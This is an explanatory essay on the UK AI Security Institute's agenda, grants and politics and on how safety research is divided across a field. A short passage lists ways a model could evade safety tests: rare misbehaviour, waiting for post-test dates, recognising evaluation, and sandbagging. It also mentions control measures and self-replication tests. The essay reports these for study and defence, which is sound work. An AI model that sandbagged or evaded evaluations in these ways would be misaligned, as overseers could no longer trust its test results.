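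In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had about two dozen researchers. Its first function was to evaluate advanced models before and after release, and its second was to do foundational safety research. The government had promised a broader scope at the launch. According to a later eWeek article, the institute was supposed to explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI completely.

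In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

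### The May 2025 agenda

Three months later, the institute published a research agenda. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* favours work on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, on risks that the most advanced AI makes especially bad, and on solutions that a government-backed organization is best placed to deliver.

| Type of work | Area | What it covers | Example |
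|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cyber misuse | Using AI to attack computer systems | More than 80 automated tests of hacking skills |
| Risk | Dual-use science | Misusing AI that is good at science | Left out of the published agenda |
| Risk | Criminal misuse | Using AI to commit other crimes | A set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement |
| Risk | Autonomous systems | AI that escapes control or does harm without oversight | 50 tasks related to whether a model could copy itself across the internet |
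| Risk | Societal resilience | Effects of widespread use, such as overreliance and job losses | Tracking how people and businesses use AI |
| Risk | Human influence | Manipulation, deception and emotional dependence | A game in which people and chatbots try to tell when a player is lying |
| Measurement | Science of evaluations | Whether tests of AI are sound | Stress-testing the institute's own claims |
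| Measurement | Capabilities post-training | Finding the most a model can do | Building better hacking agents than a model's ordinary users would have |
| Solution | Safeguard analysis | Defences against misuse | Attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters |
| Solution | Control | Measures that work even if a model tries to get around them | Imitations of the systems inside AI companies |
| Solution | Alignment | Building AI that doesn't try to cause harm | Theory and experiments on debate |

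The three factors help to choose problems, but not to choose between methods for the same problem, and they don't include a project's chance of success. The third factor explains much of the list. A university can study how criminals might use a chatbot, but it can't easily ask the police or the intelligence agencies which crimes worry them most.

Most of the six risk areas rely on tests of models, and many of those tests could fail together if models learned to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The areas may therefore be less diversified than they look, even though a mistake about cyberattacks needn't affect the work on emotional dependence. The agenda describes three ways models could evade the tests. A model might misbehave so rarely that a limited number of trials would miss it, wait for signs that the date was later than any test before release, or recognize that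 someone was testing it. The institute seems well aware of this risk, since it planned to compare several ways of catching sandbagging, including linear probes and reading a model's chain of thought.

### From measuring risks to reducing them

In its first year or so, the AI Security Institute was best known for testing models. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from around the time of the agenda, explains that models were improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and that better tests would only measure that gap. The institute therefore decided to expand its own research on safeguards, control and alignment, and to fund others to work on them.

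Its researchers often decide which solutions to study by first sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular place. One sketch was an argument that an imaginary AI agent working inside an AI company wouldn't leak sensitive data. It depended on three claims: that the people attacking the safety measures had brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the measures worked at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the company was cautious when it used the test results to estimate the risk. If there is little evidence for one of these claims, it becomes a research topic.

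The alignment team uses the same approach. One of its sketches, for scalable oversight, had a gap because nobody could reliably find the unusual inputs that might cause a model to behave maliciously. The team made finding these inputs a separate problem, which interpretability researchers could work on without having to explain a whole model. Others continued to work on scalable oversight, assuming for the moment that somebody would solve that problem.

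This is a sensible way to divide work among complementary agendas, because a safety case with one unsupported claim doesn't show that a system is safe. However, this approach can only find gaps in an argument that someone has already thought of. If debate turned out to be a poor way to make AI honest, filling every gap in a safety case based on debate would achieve little. The institute needs other people to work on different arguments, and it can fund them through grants without hiring a team for each one.

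### Paying for agendas it does not staff

The institute has run three main grant programmes. The first, on systemic safety, supported 20 projects on the risks of relying on AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. The second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 each, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects.

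Challenge Fund applicants had to propose work that fitted the institute's remit and wouldn't happen without the money. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears and only after progress reports, which is easier for a university to manage than for a small nonprofit with little cash. These terms protect taxpayers but probably discourage some of the groups with the most unusual ideas.

The third programme, the Alignment Project, is much larger. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

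The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded, about one in 13 of the original applicants. The average grant was roughly £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects. The extra partners allowed the programme to support many more agendas.

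The grants are very different from the institute's own alignment work, which focuses on proving that AI systems will be honest. One went to LawZero for Scientist AI. Others fund economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems in check, and a Stanford group that is trying to make the results of training more predictable. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also invited proposals on topics it hadn't listed, and suggested looking at lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas.

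A grant is also easier to end than a team. If the Stanford work fails, UK AISI can let the grant run out and has no staff to retrain. But the institute has less control over what the researchers do, and still has to provide experts to advise them. Researchers also take a risk if they turn down other work to apply, because the programme may not reopen as planned. The institute said in February 2026 that applications would reopen that summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

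Another difficulty is that the institute tests models from some of the companies that help pay for its grants. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. METR avoids this problem by refusing company money. The expert reviewers should make it hard for a company to steer a particular grant, and the money goes to outside researchers, not the institute's testers. Still, an institute that relies on a company for both early access to models and grant money has two reasons not to upset it.

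### Did the new name narrow the research?

The main critics of the new name were people worried about harms AI is already causing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the government institute's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quotes his warning that a range of harms might go unaddressed, including some that the government had earlier promised to tackle through the institute.

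The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told DIGIT that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle similarly told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always worked on (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through a competition for ideas to make AI fairer.

This answer is only partly convincing, because it is hard to reconcile with the government's specific mention of bias and misinformation at the launch. Hogarth could still be right about what the staff actually did, since summit promises don't reliably show what people work on. If few of them had worked on bias, the change had little immediate effect on the research. But it ruled out expanding that work later, and it meant that an institute with early access to frontier models would not use that access to study bias.

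In other respects the research became broader. In 2025 the institute added work on societal resilience, which includes the effects of AI on jobs and the mass spread of AI-generated content. These topics go well beyond national security in the usual sense. Its work on human influence covers people's emotional attachment to chatbots. The institute also launched the Alignment Project five months after its name change, and alignment is among the topics closest to what people used to mean by AI safety.

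The critics were right about bias, but the evidence for a wider retreat from safety is weak. Some observers saw another move away from safety in October 2025, when Adam Beaumont, the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became the institute's interim director. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read the appointment as a sign of a shift towards security and defence. Two months later Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, praised a "clearer, more focused remit", but the same review describes work on alignment, sandbagging and self-replication, as well as a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants.

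### Budget, staff and a new department in 2026

The institute's budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations". That was a 9% cut even before inflation. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute over an unspecified period. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

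The same announcement included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, a different task from the institute's. Ministers can therefore change the country's portfolio by creating a new organization, without changing the institute's agenda. But the lab and the institute both need people who understand biology and AI, so they might easily end up competing for the same few experts.

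By October 2026 the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and was growing quickly. Its website listed three kinds of technical research, close to its priorities in May 2025: monitoring how AI is developing, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing safeguards, alignment and control. One of its recent studies found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap matters to governments because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

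The institute's place in government has been less stable. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for increasing the civil service's use of AI. A new AI Taskforce there is meant to find opportunities for growth.

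In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls the reorganization a mistake. Such changes cost money for new computer systems and salaries, and staff lose a lot of working time sorting out who is responsible for what. According to Raconteur, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganizations. Moving researchers to a new agenda causes similar losses, but a reorganization doesn't give the institute a new agenda in return.

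The institute's leaders changed at about the same time. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set it up, became director in August, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). In September Jade Leung stepped down as full-time chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had worked on safety at the original taskforce and later set the institute's research strategy, which may be one reason its priorities barely changed.

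### The United States and Canada

The US government set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology at almost the same time as the UK set up its own. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation. CAISI's new job was to set voluntary standards with companies and to test models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

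Both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months, and both kept testing for weapons and hacking. The American change went further because it shifted the institute's goal from warning people about the industry to promoting it. CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how a political priority can become a research question. It compared the models' performance and security with those of American models, which any testing body might do, but it also measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for tests of that kind two months earlier. The US government thus added testing for one form of bias to its institute's work, whereas British ministers had removed bias from their institute's remit.

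In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, meant to help businesses adopt them with confidence. This work is useful, and insecure agents are dangerous, but the initiative is very different from the British institute's research on whether a very capable system could be made honest.

Canada's AI Safety Institute divides its research into two parts. Researchers propose the projects in one part, through the research organization CIFAR, and the government chooses those in the other, through the National Research Council. As long as both parts keep their funding, a minister can request quick answers on a particular threat without taking money from the researchers' own ideas. The institute launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. It and CIFAR also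 support the Alignment Project, which lets the institute share in a research portfolio that it couldn't afford alone.

### What government adds and what it demands

A government institute can often get access that a nonprofit can't. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, some before their release. It worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards. It also has priority access to public supercomputers. But companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and they decide how long it has to test them, which can be less than a week.

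Access to secret information may be a bigger advantage. The institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and with defence scientists, who can tell it which attacks hostile states are attempting. But outsiders can't check some of the resulting research. The published agenda omits dual-use science, and the institute says it can't reveal all its methods and objectives. MIRI also lost outside feedback when it decided to keep its research private. The institute is in a better position than MIRI because officials with security clearance can review its work, but they may share its assumptions.

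The third advantage is that ministers listen. Few nonprofits could get a prime minister to respond to a finding as quickly as Burnham did. On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to him about the progress of AI, and the next day he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, traced these comments to the institute's research. The institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could finish alone was at first doubling every eight months, that by February it was doubling in under five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

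Influence like this makes it harder for an institute to stay independent. When a prime minister has used its results to argue for a policy, later results that weaken the argument are awkward for both the institute and the prime minister. The institute may also have to decide what role it wants if Parliament passes stricter laws. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If it became a regulator, companies that now share unreleased models with it might be more guarded, and its researchers would lose some of the access that makes their work valuable.

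Elections and changes of minister are the hardest problem for research that takes many years. A theory of how to make AI honest could easily take longer than one parliament to develop, and a new minister might reasonably want results sooner. The institute has some protection, because its budget plan runs to 2030 and survived the change of prime minister. The outside grants probably help too. A minister who lost interest in alignment could reassign the institute's own team within weeks, but would find it slower and more embarrassing to cancel 60 projects at universities and nonprofits, some of them partly funded by other governments.

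## Should an organization balance its own research or fill gaps in the field?

When UK AISI chose topics for its alignment grants, it looked for areas it thought other safety researchers underrated. A research organization could assign its own staff the same way, by finding out what everyone else is working on and doing something different. Its portfolio might then look unbalanced, with every researcher on one unpopular agenda, while the field became better balanced.

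### Covering the assumptions

Krakovna argued in 2017 for something like filling gaps in the field. Nobody knows how advanced AI will work, so every safety team has to make assumptions about it, and some of them will be wrong. On this view, an agenda is worth supporting if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, so its value depends partly on what other teams are doing. Krakovna described several ways in which assumptions differ and suggested where the field had done little research.

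| Axis | One end | Other end | Neglected in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of future AI to today's | Test current systems | Work from first principles | Medium similarity, and less popular algorithms |
| Level of abstraction | Write down specific rules | Find a general definition or procedure | Abstract work on side effects, practical work on AI that games its reward |
| Source of the goal | Define a concept directly | Learn it from human feedback | Whichever approach few people had tried on a given problem |
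| Design of the AI | One unified agent | Many separately trained parts | The modular end |

MIRI's research was controversial, but Krakovna thought it quite useful because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. A second institute like MIRI would have added much less. By the same reasoning, MIRI left a gap in the field when it closed its agent foundations team in 2024, even if that was the right decision for MIRI.

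Researchers have since filled some of the 2017 gaps. Krakovna wanted more work on modular systems, in which some parts could keep others in check. Models that monitor other models now do roughly this, and Google DeepMind treats monitoring as a priority. An organization that chose an agenda from the old list might find many others already working on it.

Krakovna's argument doesn't say how many people an unpopular assumption deserves. Philosophers of science have studied that question with simple mathematical models.

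### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with the 18th-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped when things burned. In Kitcher's hypothetical case, the evidence favours phlogiston over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist always followed the better-supported theory, the whole profession would change sides that afternoon. Each chemist would be acting sensibly, but nobody would be working on a theory with a 49% chance of being right.

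Kitcher analyses a simpler case, in which chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build physical models of it by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them. If only model-building can solve the problem, they never find the structure.

In one version of the analysis, n people working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people bring it towards that limit. Kitcher assumes that both methods can't succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. If N people are available, the best number to put on the first method is

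n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and that k is 0.05. A community of 100 should put about 55 people on X-rays and 45 on models, which gives it a 74% chance of success, compared with 50% if everyone uses X-rays. A community of ten should put everyone on X-rays, because ten people are too few to exhaust the better method.

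An institute belongs to a larger community, so it shouldn't divide its staff as if it were working alone. The table shows how much 12 people would raise the chance of success if 88 others were already working.

| The institute's twelve people | If all 88 others use X-rays | If the others are split 49 and 39 |
|---|---|---|
| All on X-rays | 0.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Six on each | 7.9 points | 2.2 points |
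| All on models | 13.5 points | 1.9 points |

When the field invests too much in some research agendas and too little in others, an organization does the most good by concentrating on the neglected ones. If other organizations have already divided their people and compute well, its choice hardly matters. It therefore needs to know something about how the field divides its resources before it can use this reasoning.

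Researchers may also spread out for selfish reasons. If they all want a prize that only one member of the successful team can win, a less crowded method becomes attractive even if it is less likely to work. With the same figures, they would settle at about 66 people on X-rays and 34 on models, for a 73% chance of success. Kitcher concludes that ambition can sometimes serve a community better than a pure desire for the truth.

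If a method needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who leaves a popular method to work on it can't achieve much alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A safety institute can do the same, which gives it an advantage over independent researchers in starting work on a neglected agenda.

### Zollman and the sharing of results

A community that starts out well divided between methods may not stay that way. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation based on a model by two economists to study how scientists respond to each other's results. In models of this kind, each scientist uses the method that currently looks better to them, sees how well it works, and hears about certain colleagues' results, then revises their beliefs and chooses again. Scientists don't test methods they have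 given up, so once everyone abandons a method, no new evidence can emerge in its favor.

When researchers share all their results, bad luck can lead them all to abandon a good method. Suppose, as a simplified example, that ten scientists each try a new method once. It works 60% of the time, but they will drop it if fewer than half of the trials they hear about succeed. If all ten share their results, there is a 17% chance that they all drop it. If they form two groups of five that don't communicate, each group has a 32% chance of dropping it, but the chance that both do is only 10%. If one group continues, it can collect more evidence and eventually persuade the other.

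Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, but that it then takes longer to reach a conclusion. He later found, in a 2010 paper, that stubbornness can have a similar benefit. According to *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture on that paper, scientists with quick access to information risk abandoning good theories too early. But stubbornness combined with poor communication is harmful, because the scientists may then never agree on the truth. MIRI's private research came close to this combination, since its researchers had strong convictions and shared little information with outsiders.

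The usual historical example is stomach ulcers. In the mid-20th century, researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause them, and returned to it decades later when they discovered the bacterium responsible. In the standard account, they gave it up because of a large study by a gastroenterologist named Palmer, who found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines whether that study was the main reason, so the example is less settled than it seemed.

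The advice to share less is also disputed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines Zollman's claim, and results in this literature depend on details such as how hard the problem is. A real community can rarely tell which version of the model describes it. The broader finding, that groups do better if they keep several options open for a while, is much more robust. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many successful ways of organizing teams work for this reason.

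A safety organization should probably publish its results but be slower to copy other groups' decisions. When Google DeepMind said the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, other groups had good reason to run their own tests before reassigning anyone.

### Counting who works on what

To find a gap, an organization needs to know roughly how many people already work on each agenda. The best public source is probably the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which estimates the staff working on each agenda it covers. Each entry also describes the agenda's theory of change and names some of the people involved. Many entries include how difficult a safety problem the agenda is meant to address, which helps with Krakovna's question about assumptions.

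The reviewers went through a lot of material, including every alignment paper they could find on the main preprint server and a year of Twitter posts. But they spent only about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the areas. Their count of more than 500 people adjusting existing models is similarly rough.

The lists of names are a poor substitute for staff numbers. The entry on pragmatic interpretability lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to do much of the technical work. It also lists Sam Marks, who by 2026 was leading Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Someone counting names could easily count the same person twice or include someone who had moved on.

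Estimates by organization have similar problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports that technical safety staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organization. Readers found a duplicated row, and one thought dozens of organizations were missing.

Such figures can show that an agenda has 200 people rather than 10, but they can't reliably distinguish 10 from 20. That difference matters to a twelve-person institute. If all its staff joined, they would more than double an agenda of 10 people but add only 60% to one of 20. The institute would do well to call a few of the people named in the entry and ask who else is working on the problem and who has stopped.

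### What 53 experts recommended

Staff numbers don't show whether a neglected area is worth entering. In *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to judge 105 areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, most of whom had published relevant papers, and 53, about half of them academics, took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

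The experts rated the importance and tractability of areas they knew on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each scale.

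| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
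| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI designs | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 59 | Embedded agency, part of agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The experts clearly preferred testing and monitoring to theory, but the exact ranking is unreliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if a fourth had given it a 3, it would have tied with tests of hacking ability. The definition of tractability also counts against agendas that need more than two years, such as most theoretical work. People chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check this because the survey was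 anonymous.

The experts agreed most about uncovering abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. Sixteen people rated that area, and their ratings had an average variance of only 0.29 across the two scales. They disagreed most about verifiable AI designs, which include some of Bengio's work on safer alternatives to agents. The average variance there was 2.80. The area's average importance rating was still 3.92, so most of the 12 raters must have given it the top score while several gave it very low ones. The second-largest disagreement was about the analysis of features and circuits, which is close to ambitious interpretability.

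An area can get a middling average score because nobody finds it exciting, or because some experts consider it essential and others a waste of time. A director who reads only the ranking can't tell which. Krakovna's argument gives a reason to look harder at areas where experts are split, since their value may depend on an assumption that most people reject but can't rule out.

The survey also doesn't show an organization how to divide the field's researchers. If every institute followed the ranking, they would all move to evaluations, just as Kitcher's chemists would all choose X-rays. The ratings are getting old, too. O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out tests of AI's ability to do AI research because too few people rated them, but this ability is now one of the main concerns about frontier models.

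### Why some gaps stay empty

An area may be empty because people have already tried it, or because the organizations that want to work on it can't afford to. The survey's experts rated controlling access to models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Irregular, an AI security company, similarly concluded in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* that many of the most important security priorities are among the hardest to carry out and need governments or several companies to work together. A small institute that moved six people into this gap would probably achieve very little.

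How good a neglected method has to be depends on how much the popular one would gain from more people. In the earlier example, with 88 people already on X-rays, a newcomer would do better to choose models even if their chance of success with unlimited staff is only 1%, because the X-ray method has almost nothing left to gain. If progress were much slower, with k at 0.01 instead of 0.05, X-rays would still benefit from more people, and models would need a chance of at least 21% to be the better choice. Safety research seems closer to the second case, because it has few finished solutions and many of its popular agendas could use more good people.

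Several organizations may also notice the same gap at once. If four institutes of twelve people all moved to model-building in the original example, the first would add 13.5 percentage points on that method, but the fourth would add only about two. The institutes could avoid this by announcing their plans early or by letting a funder choose among them. Krakovna suggested that funders could filter out weak proposals and then use a lottery, so that they don't always favour the same kind of work.

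In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that junior researchers had copied Redwood's work on AI control without understanding the reasons for it. The commenter imagined a more drastic solution: merging about ten groups, including METR, Redwood, ARC and FAR.AI, under one leader who would divide up the people and money. The commenter was unsure whether this would be an improvement. A merger would prevent accidental duplication, but one person's mistake about an agenda could then affect all the groups, a risk that having separate institutes is supposed to avoid.

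### Shared funders and careers

Separate institutes may still make the same bets if they depend on the same funders. Coefficient Giving had funded or invited work in all four of the promising areas that O'Brien and colleagues discuss in detail. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a few others are also among the funders. Many of these projects might not exist without them, and the overlap doesn't show that they have bad judgement. But if one funder underrates an assumption, every institute that wants its support has a reason to avoid research that relies on it.

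A shared funder also creates a financial risk, though this may matter less than the funder's influence on what people study. Suppose ten institutes each have a 10% chance of success if they keep their funding, and a 20% chance of losing it. With separate funders, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%. With one funder, so that they all keep or lose their funding together, it is about 52%.

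The discussion about merging groups was a response to *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), which makes a broader charge. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers spent a decade helping companies build more capable AI and found reasons to call this safety work. For example, some joined a project to let OpenAI's models browse the web, partly because a model that could look things up might be more honest. That project led to ChatGPT. Ngo thinks people find it hard to consider alternatives because they want to keep their place in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security".

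Ngo offers personal experience as evidence. Ngo joined OpenAI in large part for the prestige, and once voted down a forum post about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably out of fear of alienating OpenAI. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, described what happened when it chose differently. In 2023 the group saw easy ways to make language models more capable, but kept quiet about them and worked on theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit pointed out that researchers get almost no credit for harmful work they decide not to do, because nobody sees it.

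This is persuasive testimony about how incentives work, but it doesn't measure how much they have narrowed the field. Kulveit added that the group's funding had improved in 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast. Incentives also differ between networks. One person in the discussion said that in their circle, having worked on capabilities at an AI company counted heavily against someone. A researcher whose idea is unwelcome in one circle may be able to pursue it in another.

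Marks defended work inside the companies. Marks argued that Ngo overrates the ability to recognize deep progress by argument alone, which leaves people vulnerable to intellectual fads, and that practical applications help to show which findings are real. Marks also thought that alignment work had left current AI systems in better shape than they might have been, for instance because people can still read much of their reasoning. Marks works at Anthropic and so has an interest in this conclusion, but also advised people who want to improve the world not to work on speeding up their favourite AI company, and recommended METR, Redwood and UK AISI, among others, as better options.

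Another participant suggested that independent researchers look for gaps by giving more weight to problems that are hard to explain or demonstrate. Companies have strong reasons to fix problems that customers and managers can easily see, such as an agent that deletes someone's files, but much less reason to work on the harder-to-see ones. The argument isn't decisive, because a problem may be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the company to wait until it is solved. Still, the argument gives a nonprofit a reason to avoid work that a company would soon do anyway.

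### Who should fill the gap

An organization's researchers may be badly suited to the work that the field needs most. Suppose a typical researcher would contribute 1.0 units in theory and 2.0 in a neglected area. A theorist who would be only 40% as productive as that researcher in the neglected area would contribute 0.8 units by moving, compared with 1.0 by staying, so someone else should fill the gap. Marks similarly argued that staff at AI companies should choose between improving current products and other safety work according to their comparative advantage.

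Gap-filling is easier for a new institute than for an old one, since the new institute can hire people for the missing agenda instead of retraining existing staff. An established institute can partly do the same through its next few hires. It can also improve the field by continuing its current agenda if that agenda is the neglected one, as MIRI's was in 2017.

Large AI companies have less freedom to specialize than outside institutes do. An outside institute can study debate on public models while others study monitoring, but it can't install a monitor inside Google or examine an unreleased version of Claude without permission. If a company has no one to test its new model or watch its agents, other organizations usually can't do that work instead. A company therefore needs to staff the work that depends on its own models before it considers what the rest of the field is missing.
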